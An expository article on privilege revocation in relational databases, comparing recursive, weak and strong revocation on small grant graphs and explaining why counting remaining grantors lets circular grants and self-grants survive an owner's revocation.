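# Circular grants and multiple grantors under recursive revocation

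## How privileges are granted, passed on and revoked

Many computer systems let users decide who else may use what they have made. Someone who creates a table in a database can let a colleague read it, let that colleague pass the permission on to others, and later take the permission back. Taking it back is difficult because the colleague may by then have the same permission from several people.

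Suppose O creates a table of employee records and lets C read it. O also lets A read it and pass the permission on, and A passes it on to C. Later O revokes the direct grant to C. C can still read the table because the grant from A is still in place.

Whether that is the right result depends on what O wanted and how one interprets A's grant. O may never have known about A's grant, and may be surprised to find C still reading the table. But O did give A the authority to choose readers, and A may need C to have access for reasons unrelated to O's. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, C keeps the permission. The manual page for PostgreSQL's *REVOKE*, the command that withdraws permissions, describes nearly the same case: if A and B have both granted a privilege to C, A can revoke A's own grant but not B's, "so C will still effectively have the privilege". To end C's access altogether,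 O has to revoke A's right to pass the permission on, along with any grants A made using it. This is harder if A also has a grant that came from C.

### Privileges, owners and the grant option

Researchers at IBM first worked through this problem in the 1970s, for an experimental database called System R. It kept its data in tables, which users queried in a language named SEQUEL, later shortened to SQL.

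*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) set out how System R's users were to share their tables. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) calls this design a milestone and describes it as the basis of the authorization models in commercial relational databases.

A privilege is permission to perform one kind of action on one object. In System R, the privileges on a table included READ, INSERT (add rows), DELETE (remove rows), UPDATE (change existing data in all or some columns) and DROP (delete the table). Other databases of the time often relied on a central administrator to grant privileges, but System R had no such administrator in the usual sense. Any user could get permission to create tables. A table's creator started with every privilege on it, and nobody else had any. The creator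 is the table's owner, called O in the examples, and all authority over the table comes from O.

An owner can grant a privilege in two ways. A plain grant lets the recipient use the privilege. A grant that carries the grant option also lets the recipient pass the privilege on, with or without the option. The difference matters as soon as a person has more than one grantor, as in this example adapted from Griffiths and Wade:

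- O grants READ and INSERT to B, with the grant option.
- O grants READ to C, with the grant option.
- B grants READ and INSERT to C, without it.

C can now read the table and insert rows, but can pass on only READ, because C's INSERT came from B alone and B withheld the grant option. B may not know that C can pass on READ, since that right came from O. If C tries to grant both privileges to someone else, System R grants only those C is entitled to give, so the recipient gets only READ.

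### The grant graph and recursive revocation

Grants are easiest to follow when drawn as a graph. Each grant graph covers one privilege on one object. Each holder is a point, and each grant is an arrow from the grantor to the recipient, so O→B means O granted the privilege to B. The three commands above produce two graphs, one for READ with the arrows O→B, O→C and B→C, and one for INSERT with only O→B and B→C.

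Each arrow represents a stored record. In the formal version by Bertino and colleagues, the record has six parts: the recipient, the privilege, the table, the time of the grant, the grantor, and a yes or no for the grant option. The record ⟨B, select, T, 10, A, yes⟩ means that A gave B the privilege of reading table T ("select" in SQL) at time 10, and that B may pass it on.

Revoking a grant removes an arrow, and in the simplest graph it is clear which other arrows must go too. Suppose O grants READ to A with the grant option, A grants it to C, and O then revokes its grant to A. Griffiths and Wade define the result of a revocation as the state the system would have reached if the revoked grant had never happened. Without O's grant, A would have had no privilege to pass on, and its grant to C would have failed. So the system has to delete A→C as well, then check any grants C made, and so on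 down the chain. Removing the grants that depended on the revoked one in this way is called recursive revocation.

That definition relies heavily on the word "depended". A grant is supported if its grantor still has the authority to make it. In a single chain, it is clear which grants are supported, but it is much less clear once A or C has a second grantor. Griffiths and Wade call the decision about what to revoke "not obvious".

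In PostgreSQL, a REVOKE command removes dependent grants only if the user adds the keyword CASCADE. Without that keyword, the command fails if any dependent grants exist, and the user has to deal with them first. Refusing the command prevents what Fujitsu's documentation for its SESAM/SQL database calls an abandoned privilege.

Cascading revocation can do a lot of damage in an ordinary organisation. Bertino and colleagues give the example of someone who changes jobs after a promotion. The privileges for the old job must be revoked, but recursive revocation also deletes every grant the person made in that job, unless something else supports the grant. The deleted grants must then be issued again, and programs that relied on them stop being valid. Bertino and colleagues propose a second kind of revocation that doesn't cascade, in which the revoker becomes the grantor of whatever the other person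 had granted using the withdrawn privilege.

All these forms of revocation change what the system permits from then on. They don't affect data that someone has already read and copied, a problem that Griffiths and Wade explicitly set aside. In System R, revocation could also take effect after a short delay, because the system checked a user's privileges on a table only once per transaction (a group of commands treated as a unit). A user who had passed the check kept access until the transaction ended.

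### Why the system must store the grantor

If users could never revoke privileges, a database would need to store very little about the history of a privilege. Griffiths and Wade begin with such a design, which needs only two rows for each user and table. One row lists the privileges that the user may pass on, and the other lists those that the user may only use. Neither row records where a privilege came from.

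Revocation breaks this design. Suppose A grants C the privileges READ, INSERT and UPDATE, and B, who has separate authority over the table, grants C READ and UPDATE. A then revokes INSERT and UPDATE. With a single row for C, the system has no way to carry out A's command properly. If it clears UPDATE, it destroys B's grant, and if it leaves UPDATE alone, it would also have to do so in a case where B had granted nothing. With a separate row for each grantor the answer is simple to read off:

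| | Before A revokes | After A revokes |
|---|---|---|
| A's grants to C | READ, INSERT, UPDATE | READ |
| B's grants to C | READ, UPDATE | READ, UPDATE |
| What C can do | READ, INSERT, UPDATE | READ, UPDATE |

System R therefore kept up to two rows for every combination of recipient, table and grantor. Recursive revocation also uses the grantor. When C loses a privilege, the system looks up the rows in which C is the grantor to find the grants it may have to revoke next.

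PostgreSQL had the same requirement. The code change *Grant options, and cascading revoke* introduced those two features and added the grantor to the stored permission record. PostgreSQL began tracking dependencies between grants of membership in roles (its term for users and groups) much later, in version 16. Before then, CASCADE had no effect on those grants.

Storing the grantor also makes it possible to enforce the usual rule that users can revoke only the grants they made. IBM's researchers had earlier chosen a different rule. *Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System* (Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger, 1974) treated revoking as a privilege in its own right, so anyone who had it for a table could take the table away from other users. The paper described the grants as a hierarchy in which a change to a parent affected all its descendants. Granting a table to Jones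 amounted to placing a copy of its definition in Jones's catalogue, and the grant failed if Jones already had a table of that name, so the question of a second grantor could hardly arise. Griffiths and Wade, who describe their work as an extension of this paper, let several people grant the same privilege to the same user, so they had to address that question.

Under the later rule, if A grants a privilege to B and B grants it to C, A cannot revoke it from C directly. In PostgreSQL, A can revoke B's grant option with CASCADE, which removes C's grant and leaves B able to use the privilege but not to share it. If C has the privilege from several people, each of them normally has to revoke it. *Privilege ownership chains*, a page in the manual for Vertica, another commercial database, states that every original grantor must revoke such a privilege to remove it completely. PostgreSQL and Vertica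 both make some exception for superusers, the accounts with administrative control of the whole database. PostgreSQL runs a superuser's REVOKE as though the owner had issued it. Since every privilege originates with the owner, a superuser can remove all of them, though possibly only with CASCADE.

In Bertino and colleagues' model, a person needs the grant option to revoke a privilege as well as to grant it. They point out that if only the grantor can revoke a grant, and the grantor has since lost the grant option, nobody can revoke it. They therefore require every grant on record to have a chain of supporting grants behind it, partly so that someone can always revoke it.

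### Four test graphs

A system can decide which grants survive a revocation by counting the grants that remain, tracing them back to the owner, considering their order, or discounting grantors who depend on the revoker. These methods all give the same result on a single chain. The four graphs below are about the smallest on which their results can differ.

Every grant in the examples carries the grant option. This avoids a case, which Godfrey illustrates in the lecture notes *SQL Authorization*, where a user loses the option but keeps the privilege. The owner grants a privilege to B with the option, B grants it to C with the option, and the owner also grants it to C without the option. When the owner revokes B's grant with CASCADE, C loses the option but keeps the privilege through the owner's direct grant.

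Each list orders the grants so that every grantor already has the privilege when passing it on. "A revokes C" means that A withdraws A's own grant to C. The last column shows what is left after that one arrow is removed, before any recursion.

| Graph | Grants | Revocation | Left before any recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grantors | O→A, O→B, A→C, B→C | A revokes C | O→A, O→B, B→C |
| Shared source | O→M, M→A, M→B, A→C, B→C | O revokes M | M→A, M→B, A→C, B→C |
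| Through the revoker | O→R, R→A, R→C, A→C | R revokes C | O→R, R→A, A→C |
| Circular | O→A, A→B, B→A | O revokes A | A→B, B→A |

In the two-grantors graph, the owner has granted the privilege to A and B, and each has granted it to C. A then revokes its grant to C, while B, whose authority does not depend on A, leaves its own grant in place.

In the shared-source graph, the owner grants the privilege to an intermediary, M, who grants it to both A and B. C again has two grantors, A and B, and neither has revoked anything. But the owner has now revoked the grant to M.

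In the graph called "through the revoker", R has granted the privilege to both A and C, and A has also granted it to C. R then revokes its grant to C but keeps its grant to A. C still has the privilege through A, who could grant it only because of R. The graph doesn't show whether R wanted C to lose access or only wanted to stop vouching for C.

Three people are enough to form a circular graph of grants. The owner grants the privilege to A, A grants it to B, and B grants it back to A. The last grant gives A nothing new at the time, since A can already use the privilege and pass it on. The owner then revokes the owner's grant to A, which leaves only B's grant to A and A's grant to B on record.

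## When another grantor's grant should keep a privilege alive

In the two-grantors graph, A withdraws its grant to C while B's grant stays on record. System R, PostgreSQL and Vertica all let C keep the privilege. The argument for that result runs as follows:

1. O gave B the grant option, which authorised B to decide who else may use the table.
2. B decided that C may use it, and B has not changed that decision.
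3. When A revokes, A withdraws only A's own decision about C.
4. So C should keep the privilege, on B's authority.

If A's revocation ended C's access despite B's grant, A could overrule B, although O gave them equal authority. B may also have planned work around C's access and would have no warning that A could end it.

Each premise can fail, though. B's authority may have come from someone who has since lost it. B may have forgotten about C, or may not know something that A has just learned. And A may have meant to deny C all access, not just to stop vouching for C.

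Keeping the privilege alive also makes access harder to remove. Where every grantor has to revoke, as in Vertica, an ordinary user who wants C's access removed has to find all the grantors and persuade each of them to act. If a project ends and only A remembers to revoke, C keeps access indefinitely.

### Losing control of onward grants

Griffiths and Wade raised an objection to their own design, which concerns the grants that C goes on to make. Their example has three grants:

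- At time 5, A grants the privilege to C.
- At time 10, B grants it to C.
- At time 15, C grants it to D.

A may have given C the privilege so that C could give it to D. Perhaps A manages C and C manages D, or C and D are programs in a pipeline, one producing data that the other consumes. When A later revokes its grant to C, A expects D to lose the privilege too. But D keeps it, because C already had B's grant when C made the grant to D. If B had made its grant later, at time 20, D would have lost the privilege.

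What happens to D therefore depends on something B did, possibly without A's knowledge. A cannot prevent this, and cannot predict it because A has no way to look up C's other grants. Griffiths and Wade call this "unattractive but acceptable" if A does not care whether D keeps the privilege, but they think the system should offer A something better if A does care.

The complaint about prediction seems stronger than the complaint about control. B could have granted the privilege to D directly at any time, so A never had sole control over whether D held it. But A had a reasonable expectation about a chain A had set up, and no way to check it.

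Their remedy is the labelled grant. When C has the same privilege from both A and B and grants it to D, a label records which of the two C is passing on. An ordinary grant does not record this. Labels add a feature of capability systems, where a privilege is a token and granting it means copying one particular token, so every copy has a single source.

In the labelled version of the example, A's grant at time 5 carries the label L1, B's grant at time 10 has no label, and C puts L1 on its grant to D at time 15. If A revokes its grant, the system also removes C's grant to D, even though C still holds every right B granted. The grant to D would survive only if C had another L1 grant from an independent source.

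The label lets A undo the grant that C made to D on A's behalf, but it doesn't let A prevent D from having the privilege. C adds the label, and Griffiths and Wade describe no command that would let A require it. C also still has B's grant, with the grant option, and can use it to give D the privilege again without a label.

### What makes a grantor independent

Griffiths and Wade let a holder keep a privilege after a revocation if the holder also has it from an "independent source". A precise definition appears in work by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, who wrote out several kinds of revocation as logical rules that a computer can run. In the notation of the test graphs, a grantor G is independent of a revoker R if there is a sequence of people p₁, p₂, …, pₙ such that:

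- p₁ is the owner O, and pₙ is G;
- each person in the sequence has granted the privilege, with the grant option, to the next, and all these grants are in force;
- none of the people in the sequence is R.

In other words, G's authority can be traced to the owner through at least one chain of grants that doesn't include R, no matter how many other chains do.

No grantor G is independent of themselves or of the owner O, because every chain to G starts with O and ends with G.

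Independence can also differ between permissions. Suppose O grants A the right to read a table but not the grant option, which A has only from R. A doesn't depend on R to read the table, but does depend on R to let others read it. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) handles this by defining independence separately for each permission.

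It matters whom a grantor is independent of. In the shared-source graph, A and B both got the privilege from M. B is independent of A because the chain O→M→B avoids A, so if A revoked its grant to C, B's grant would be a good reason for C to keep the privilege.

But in the test O revokes M's privilege, and A and B both got their authority from M alone. C still has two grantors on record at that moment, and they may well have judged C separately, but they amount to a single source of authority. Removing M's grants leaves A and B with nothing to pass on, so C loses the privilege too.

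### Two statements that disagree

Griffiths and Wade give two accounts of when a holder keeps a privilege, and the accounts conflict on the graph called "through the revoker". In that graph, R revokes its own grant to C, but C also has a grant from A, whose authority comes from R.

Their formal definition treats the revoked grant as if it had never happened. Without R→C, the history is O→R, R→A, A→C. Each grantor has the privilege at the time of the grant, so each grant succeeds and C keeps the privilege.

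They then describe tracing C's grants back to the table's creator. C should keep the privilege unless every path "passes through the revoker". The only path left is O→R→A→C, which passes through R, so C loses the privilege.

The formal definition removes one arrow from the graph and keeps whatever the remaining arrows still support. The tracing rule instead disregards every grant that depends on R's authority when determining whether C keeps the privilege, even a grant that A made and has not withdrawn.

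Griffiths and Wade's published procedure follows the formal definition in this case. It deletes R's grant to C and then checks the grants C has made to others, but it never removes A's grant to C, because A has lost no privileges.

The tracing rule may be loosely worded. It comes in a passage about circular grants, and the conflict disappears if "the revoker" is replaced by "the revoked grant", since the path O→R→A→C doesn't use the grant R→C. Taken literally, the rule would also mean that whenever the owner revokes a grant to C, C loses the privilege however many other people had granted it, because every path passes through the owner. Still, the literal rule is a coherent policy, and some revokers would want it.

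### Weak and strong revocation

In 2001 Hagström and colleagues published a classification that treats these as two separate operations, so that the revoker can choose. They sorted revocations by three questions, each with two possible answers, which gives eight kinds:

- Does the revocation reach the people to whom the holder passed the privilege? A global revocation does. A local one does not, like the non-cascading revocation that Bertino and colleagues proposed.
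- Does it remove the holder's grants from other grantors who depend on the revoker? A strong revocation does, and a weak one leaves them.
- Does it delete the grant, or suspend it? To suspend a grant, the revoker issues a negative authorisation, a stored prohibition that overrides the grant without erasing it.

The second question is the one that divides the two statements from 1976. For revocations that delete grants and are global, Cramer and colleagues set out the steps in their 2014 paper. A weak global delete of R's grant to C works like this:

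1. Delete R→C.
2. If anyone has now lost the right to pass the privilege on, delete every grant that person made. Repeat until nobody else loses it.

A strong global delete adds to the second step. When someone loses the right to pass the privilege on, the system also deletes the grants that person received from anyone who is not independent of R.

| Graph and revocation | Weak global delete | Strong global delete |
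|---|---|---|
| Two grantors: A revokes C | C keeps the privilege through O→B→C | C keeps it, because B is independent of A |
| Shared source: O revokes M | M, A, B and C all lose it | M, A, B and C all lose it |
| Through the revoker: R revokes C | C keeps it through O→R→A→C | C loses it, because A depends on R |

On these graphs, weak revocation matches the formal definition from 1976, and strong revocation matches the tracing rule.

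The bottom right cell follows the program code in the paper by Cramer and colleagues, which differs from the paper's written steps. Under those steps, C would keep the privilege, because the extra deletions apply only to someone who has lost the right to pass it on, and C keeps that right while A's grant remains. The code has no such condition. Once the system deletes any grant to C, it also deletes the grants to C from everyone who depends on R. This fits the stated purpose of a strong revocation. It also fits *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, by Aucher, Barker and colleagues, which leaves other people's grants to the holder intact only if they are independent of the revoker. The written steps in the 2019 version still have the condition, so anyone who implements strong revocation from them could get a weak one on this graph, where the difference matters.

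A good argument for giving R this power is that R already has most of it. R could revoke the grant to A, and since A has no other source, A's grant to C would go too. R could then grant the privilege to A again, but everyone else who got it from A would have lost it in the process. A strong revocation takes the privilege from C without taking it from the others. The definition of independence fits this argument well, because the grantors who are not independent of R are exactly the ones R could cut off by revoking R's own grants.

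The argument against it is that A can no longer rely on its own grants. Even if R has made no grant to C, these definitions allow R to grant C the privilege and immediately make a strong revocation, which would also delete A's grant. A can then choose only readers whom R does not veto. Some organisations want that, but it differs from O or R giving A the grant option and leaving A to decide.

Strong global deletion can also delete too much. *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control* (Ambrossio, 2017) gives an example in which A grants a privilege to B and C, and B also grants it to C. A then makes a strong global delete against B. This removes B's grant to C, as expected, but it also removes A's own grant to C, since A is not independent of itself. C loses access only because B had also granted it the privilege.

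Cramer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want this behaviour, though they built it into their 2014 program to stay faithful to the earlier definitions. They would remove dependent grantors' grants only from the person the revoker targets, not from people further down the chain. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, point out that the outcome also depends on whether A or B acts first. C loses everything if B makes the grant to C just before A revokes B's grant, but is unaffected if A revokes just before B makes it.

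These later works also changed the vocabulary. Ambrossio, like Cramer and Casini, uses "strong" for a revocation that overrides every other grantor, including independent ones. On the two-grantors graph, such a revocation would remove B's grant to C. They use "predecessor-takes-precedence" for what Hagström and colleagues called strong, because the person earlier in the chain prevails. Ambrossio thinks it unwise to let everyone with the grant option override independent grantors, and proposes a separate permission for doing so.

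### Matching the rule to the reason

Whether C should keep the privilege depends a good deal on the revoker's reason for withdrawing it, which the graph does not record.

A change of job is the easiest case. C moves to another department, and R no longer needs C to read the table. Nothing has happened to make C less reliable, and A may need C to have access in the new post, so a weak revocation fits. For the same reason, Cramer and colleagues would use a local revocation, which leaves in place the grants C made to others while in the old job.

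Weak revocation also suits a grant that is no longer needed. Ambrossio describes a user, A, who goes through old grants and finds one to C, whom A does not remember and has no reason to trust or distrust. Ambrossio recommends a weak global delete, which leaves things practically as if A had never trusted C. This result is very close to the formal definition of 1976.

Letting another grantor's grant keep a privilege alive works less well if the grantors had the same need. Suppose A and B both gave an auditor access for an annual review. Once the review is over, neither grant has a purpose, but A's revocation leaves B's grant in place. Even a strong revocation by A wouldn't remove it, because B is independent of A, so somebody has to remind B to revoke it.

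The question is harder when the revoker has lost trust in the holder. Aucher and colleagues think a weak global delete is suitable in that case if the revoker still trusts the other grantors to judge for themselves. That is reasonable if the other grantors know what the revoker knows. If R has caught C leaking data and A has not heard about it, A's grant is based on what A believed before the leak, so it is a poor reason to let C keep reading the table.

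Deleting A's grant may not be enough either, because A still has the grant option and could give C the privilege again. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues explain how a negative authorisation deals with this in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. If Alice issues one against Bob, he stays blocked even if someone who got the grant option from Alice later grants him access.

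When several people can block one another's grants, working out whether a given person has access becomes NP-complete under the definition the paper considers safe, so no known method is fast in every case. Limiting the length of chains or arranging the users in a strict hierarchy makes the problem manageable.

Ambrossio recommends a lasting block of this kind for someone caught leaking, and also overriding independent grantors if the revoker has the right to do so. For someone leaving to join a rival company, Ambrossio recommends blocking that person but keeping the grants they made earlier, since they never misused the privilege.

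In another case, A hears a rumour that B has taken a bribe, but doesn't know whether it is true. Ambrossio has A suspend B's existing grants, tell the other users about the rumour, and leave them free to grant the privilege again if they know the rumour is false. This seems better than leaving the other grants alone or banning B outright, because the other grantors still decide for themselves, but must decide again knowing what A knows. The suspension applies only to grantors who depend on A, unless A has the special right to override the rest.

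A compromised account fits none of these rules well. Griffiths and Wade's design assumes that the system has correctly identified every user. If someone steals C's password, the reason for keeping C's privilege no longer applies, even if B is independent of A, because A and B decided to trust C, not the thief. But on the two-grantors graph, weak and strong revocation by A both leave B's grant in force, so the thief can still read the table.

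The remedy is to block logins to the account or to suspend every grant to it, regardless of who made the grant. Suspending the grants is better than deleting them, because C will presumably get the account back and should then have the same access as before. Grants made from the account are harder to deal with, since some are C's and some may be the thief's, and an administrator can separate them only by knowing roughly when the theft took place.

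If the thief has R's account instead, the thief could use strong revocation to remove every grant C received from anyone who depends on R. The thief could do the same to any other reader by first granting them the privilege and then revoking it. Under weak revocation, the thief could still revoke R's own grants and any that depend on them, but could not remove a particular grant made by A while leaving A's authority intact.

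## Why circular grants defeat a count of remaining grantors

Weak and strong revocation both need a way to tell whether someone has lost the right to pass a privilege on. The simplest way is to count the grants that person has left. After a revocation, the system would:

1. Delete the revoked grant.
2. Count the grants of the same privilege that the recipient still has, from anyone.
3. Stop if there is at least one. If there are none, delete every grant the recipient made, and go back to step 2 for each person who received one.

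Under the counting rule, a holder keeps a privilege as long as at least one incoming grant remains, regardless of what supports that grant. Only incoming grants with the grant option count towards keeping the grants the holder has made to others.

The rule is attractive because the system checks only the records of the person who has just lost a grant. It doesn't trace where the other grantors got their authority, and it stops if the count is above zero. The lecture notes in Purdue University's *Database Security* describe the rule as a variation on System R's method, meant to avoid cascades of revocations. Griffiths and Wade thought readers might expect this rule, but rejected it because it doesn't detect circular grants.

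PostgreSQL's developers came to the same rule in 2004 while correcting a different fault, which Tom Lane explained on their mailing list in *Bogus permissions display in 7.4*. The fault appears in the two-grantors graph if C also grants the privilege to D. When O revokes its grant to A, A's grant to C must be deleted, but C still has the privilege from B. PostgreSQL deleted C's grant to D anyway. Lane considered recording which of the two grants to C the grant to D relied on, much as Griffiths and Wade's labels do, but thought this would be "horribly messy". He instead proposed checking whether C still had the privilege from another grantor before deleting any grant C had made.

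### Why the count works without circles

Suppose people should keep the privilege exactly when a chain of existing grants leads to them from O. If the graph contains no circles, and every grantor had the privilege before the revocation, the counting rule always gives the correct result.

To see why, let the count run until it stops, pick anyone other than O who still has the privilege, and walk backwards:

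1. This person has at least one incoming grant. Choose one and step back to its grantor.
2. If the grantor is O, the walk is over. If not, the grantor must also have an incoming grant, because otherwise the system would have deleted everything the grantor had granted. Choose one and step back again.
3. The walk can't reach the same person twice, since that would make a circle. There are finitely many holders, so the walk has to end.
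4. It can end only at O, the one person whose grants need no incoming grant behind them.

So everyone who keeps the privilege has a chain from O. Conversely, anyone who still has a chain from O keeps the privilege, even when grants form a circle. The first person on the chain has a grant from O, so their count never reaches zero and the system never deletes their grant to the second person. The same reasoning protects each later grant in the chain. The counting rule can therefore go wrong only by leaving someone with a privilege they should have lost.

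The count works when several grantors all depend on one person, as the shared-source graph shows. When O revokes M's privilege, M has no grantors left, so the system deletes M's grants to A and B. A and B then have no grantors either, so the system deletes their grants to C. Deleting A's grant lowers C's count from two to one, and deleting B's lowers it to zero, so C loses the privilege.

### What happens on the circular graph

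In the circular graph, where A and B have granted the privilege to each other, O's revocation lowers A's count from two to one, because B's grant is still on record. The system stops there and never examines B.

| Graph and revocation | What the count finds | Who keeps the privilege, apart from O | Does each have a chain from O? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grantors: A revokes C | C has one grant left, from B | A, B and C | Yes |
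| Shared source: O revokes M | M has none, then A, B and C have none | Nobody | |
| Through the revoker: R revokes C | C has one grant left, from A | R, A and C | Yes |
| Circular: O revokes A | A has one grant left, from B | A and B | No |

A and B each keep the privilege because of the other's grant. They can also still pass it on, and anyone they grant it to will have a count of at least one.

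O can't undo this by revoking again, because users can revoke only the grants they made and O has none left. Granting A the privilege again and then revoking it would only raise A's count from one to two and return it to one. A or B could end the arrangement by revoking their own grant, but they benefit from it. In a system with negative authorisations, O could block them both. In Bertino and colleagues' version, however, blocking one person doesn't block those to whom that person has granted the privilege, so O would have to find and block each of them separately.

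Lane noticed the problem while writing the code for his new check. He described the same circle of grants and concluded that the owner "effectively cannot revoke" the privilege. He added that the holder "does not even need a partner in crime". A can grant the privilege to itself, with the grant option, while O's grant is still in force. When O revokes, the system finds one remaining grant to A, made by A, and revokes nothing else.

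A self-grant is the smallest circle, and it makes the weakness look much worse. Griffiths and Wade described users obtaining privileges circularly through "collusion", which suggests that at least two people must cooperate. With a self-grant, A needs only one extra command, and nobody else has to agree or even know. A must run it before the revocation, because afterwards A would have nothing to grant.

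Banning self-grants would not be enough, because A could form a circle through a second account or a willing colleague. A self-grant is easy to spot because the same name appears as grantor and recipient, but in a longer circle each record looks like an ordinary grant from one user to another.

The code Lane was replacing would have removed these circles, because it deleted onward grants without checking whether the holder had another source. Checking for another source protected C's legitimate grant to D, but it would also let a circle survive. Lane therefore made PostgreSQL refuse circular grants, though Reshke (2026), in *check_circularity does not prevent from creating circular grants*, reported a self-grant that it still accepts.

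The new check did not work. In 2012, Daniel German's *BUG #6728* described a user who kept a privilege through a second grantor, while the two people that user had granted it to lost theirs. Lane had tried to correct this fault eight years earlier. PostgreSQL stores a privilege and the option to grant it as separate bits, and the code had compared the wrong ones, so cascading revocations kept removing too much until this was corrected. Lane explained in *Fix cascading privilege revoke to notice when privileges are still held* that the code had been wrong since version 8.0.

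A circle of grants is harmless as long as a chain of grants from O still reaches it. Suppose O has also granted the privilege directly to B, so that A and B each have a grant from O and a grant from the other. If O revokes its grant to A, A still has the privilege through O→B→A, and the counting rule correctly preserves it. If O later revokes its grant to B too, A and B still have grants from each other, so the rule lets both keep the privilege even though no chain from O reaches them.

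### Two consistent answers

The counting rule tests a local condition: anyone other than O has the privilege if and only if someone who has it has granted it to them. On the circular graph, this condition determines who has the privilege only until O revokes.

Write *a* = 1 if A has the privilege and *a* = 0 if not, and use *b* in the same way for B. While O's grant is in force, A has the privilege whatever B's position is, so *a* = 1. B has it if A does, so *b* = 1 as well. Nothing else fits. After O revokes, the conditions are:

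- *a* = *b*, because A's only grant comes from B;
- *b* = *a*, because B's only grant comes from A.

Both equations hold when *a* and *b* are both 1 and when both are 0. A system that checked every holder against the local condition would accept either answer. For a self-grant, the condition reduces to *a* = *a*, which holds for either value.

On a graph without circles, the condition has only one solution, because one can work outwards from O and settle each person after all of that person's grantors. *Reducing Fuzzy Answer Set Programming to Model Finding in Fuzzy Logics* (2011) proves a similar result for logic programs, which consist of rules of the form "this holds if that holds". If a program's rules contain no loops, its intended answers are exactly those that satisfy the local conditions. The proof uses the same kind of backward walk, which must reach some member twice if the set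 is finite and every member depends on another.

Computer memory management has had this problem since the 1960s. A program creates objects in memory that point to one another, and the system has to work out which ones it can delete to free space. In reference counting, each object stores the number of pointers to it, and the system frees the object when that number reaches zero. *Cyclic Reference Counting with Permanent Objects* credits the method to Collins in 1960 and McBeth with noticing in 1963 that it never frees circular structures. If two objects point to each other, both counts stay at one even after the rest of the program has lost access to them.

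In *A Unified Theory of Garbage Collection*, Bacon, Cheng and Rajan (2004) use two objects that point only to each other to show that the equations for the counts have two solutions, one with both counts at zero and one with both at one. Reference counting gives the larger solution because it starts from counts that may be too high and lowers them only when a pointer disappears, which never happens inside an isolated circle. The main alternative, tracing, gives the smaller solution because it starts from the objects the program can use directly and follows pointers outwards. The two solutions differ only in the circular structures that should have been freed. Tracing authority from the owner would remove circular grants in the same way.

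A leftover circle of grants is more dangerous than a leftover circle of objects in memory. The objects only waste space, because nothing in the running program can reach them, but A and B can still read the table and give others read access. Memory managers that use reference counting can clean up circles with an occasional trace, wasting some memory in the meantime. If a database did the same, A and B would keep their access until the next trace.

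### Whether circular support should count

Since the local condition permits both answers, the choice between them needs some other reason. The argument for removing the privilege from both A and B is short:

1. All authority over the table begins with O.
2. A grantor can pass on only authority that the grantor has, so a grant moves authority but never creates it.
3. After O revokes, no grant from outside reaches A or B.
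4. So any authority A has must come from B, and any that B has must come from A. Neither has a source, and neither should keep the privilege.

The same argument applies to a circle of any size, and to everyone whose only grants come from people in the circle. Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan, in *Integrity and Security*, the slides for a database textbook, require every grant to lie on a path from the root of the graph. In their example, two users grant a privilege to each other. When the administrator at the root revokes the grant to the first user, both remaining grants must also be revoked.

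The second step holds even though A and B each had real authority from O when they made their grants to each other. A also had real authority when making the grant in a plain chain from O to A to B, yet recursive revocation certainly removes B's privilege there. Anyone who accepts recursive revocation has therefore already accepted that a grant needs continuing support. Griffiths and Wade's formal definition gives the same result, because if O had never made the grant to A, A's grant to B would have failed, and then B's grant to A would have failed too.

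B's grant gives A no access that A didn't already have, but under the counting rule it protects A from revocation by O. Lane remarked that the grant option is normally a revocable right, whereas nobody can revoke the owner's rights over the table. A circle would give A the same security as the owner, although O never granted it and B didn't have it to give.

The best objection to removing A's privilege is that B may have had good reasons for granting it back to A. Suppose A sets up a table of employee records for O and grants access to B, who runs the payroll. B later checks A's work, decides that payroll needs A to have access, and grants it in case A's original grant lapses. When A changes jobs, O revokes the original grant. B's decision was careful and honest, and it had nothing to do with O's reason for trusting A. Removing A's privilege overrides that decision, and B also loses access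 despite having done nothing wrong.

All of that can be true without giving B any authority. B may judge A independently of O, but B's right to act on that judgement came from O through A, and O has withdrawn it. In the two-grantors graph, B's decision deserves respect because O still authorises B to decide who reads the table, but here O no longer does. B's opinion is a good reason for O to make a new grant, but it does not replace that grant.

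The non-cascading revocation proposed by Bertino and colleagues preserves B's decision to grant A access without leaving a circle. If O uses it to revoke A's grant, O replaces A as B's grantor. The record then contains O→B and B→A, so A keeps access through B's grant, which now traces back to O. O can end both people's access by revoking B's grant with an ordinary cascading revocation, which was impossible with the circle. However, O must be willing to act as B's grantor, and may be surprised that A still has access.

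The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily O can correct them. If the system removes a circle that O wanted to keep, O can grant the privilege to B again, and B can grant it to A. If the system keeps a circle that O wanted to remove, O has no grant left to revoke.

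## Tracing authority back to the owner

Under the reachability rule, a holder keeps a privilege only if a chain of existing grants leads from the owner, O, to that holder. On the circular graph, neither A nor B has such a chain once O has revoked, so both lose the privilege.

### The smallest set of supported holders

To state the rule exactly, take the grants that remain on record for one privilege once the revoked grant is gone. Call a set of people closed if:

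- it contains O;
- whenever it contains a person, it also contains everyone to whom that person has granted the privilege with the grant option.

The supported holders are the smallest closed set. They can use the privilege and pass it on, and the grants they have made are the supported grants. Anyone outside the set who has a plain grant from a supported holder can use the privilege but not pass it on. These people are added last because they can't support anyone else.

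Requiring the smallest closed set excludes any circle that receives no grant from outside. If a closed set contains such a circle, removing the whole circle leaves a smaller set that is still closed, so the smallest set can't contain it. In the circular graph, both {O} and {O, A, B} are closed after O revokes. They match the two answers that the local condition allowed, and the smallest is {O}.

There is only one smallest closed set, because any intersection of closed sets is also closed. Each set contains O, so the intersection does too. If a person is in every set, each set also contains everyone to whom that person has granted the privilege with the grant option, and so does the intersection. The intersection of all the closed sets is therefore closed and lies inside every other closed set.

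This set consists of the people with a chain from O, because every closed set must contain everyone on such a chain, one after another, and the people with chains themselves form a closed set.

Once the system has identified who is supported, it can delete the unsupported grants in any order. An unsupported grant comes from someone no chain from O reaches, so no chain from O can use it, and deleting it doesn't change who is supported. The counting rule's result doesn't depend on the order either, though it may include circles that have been cut off from O.

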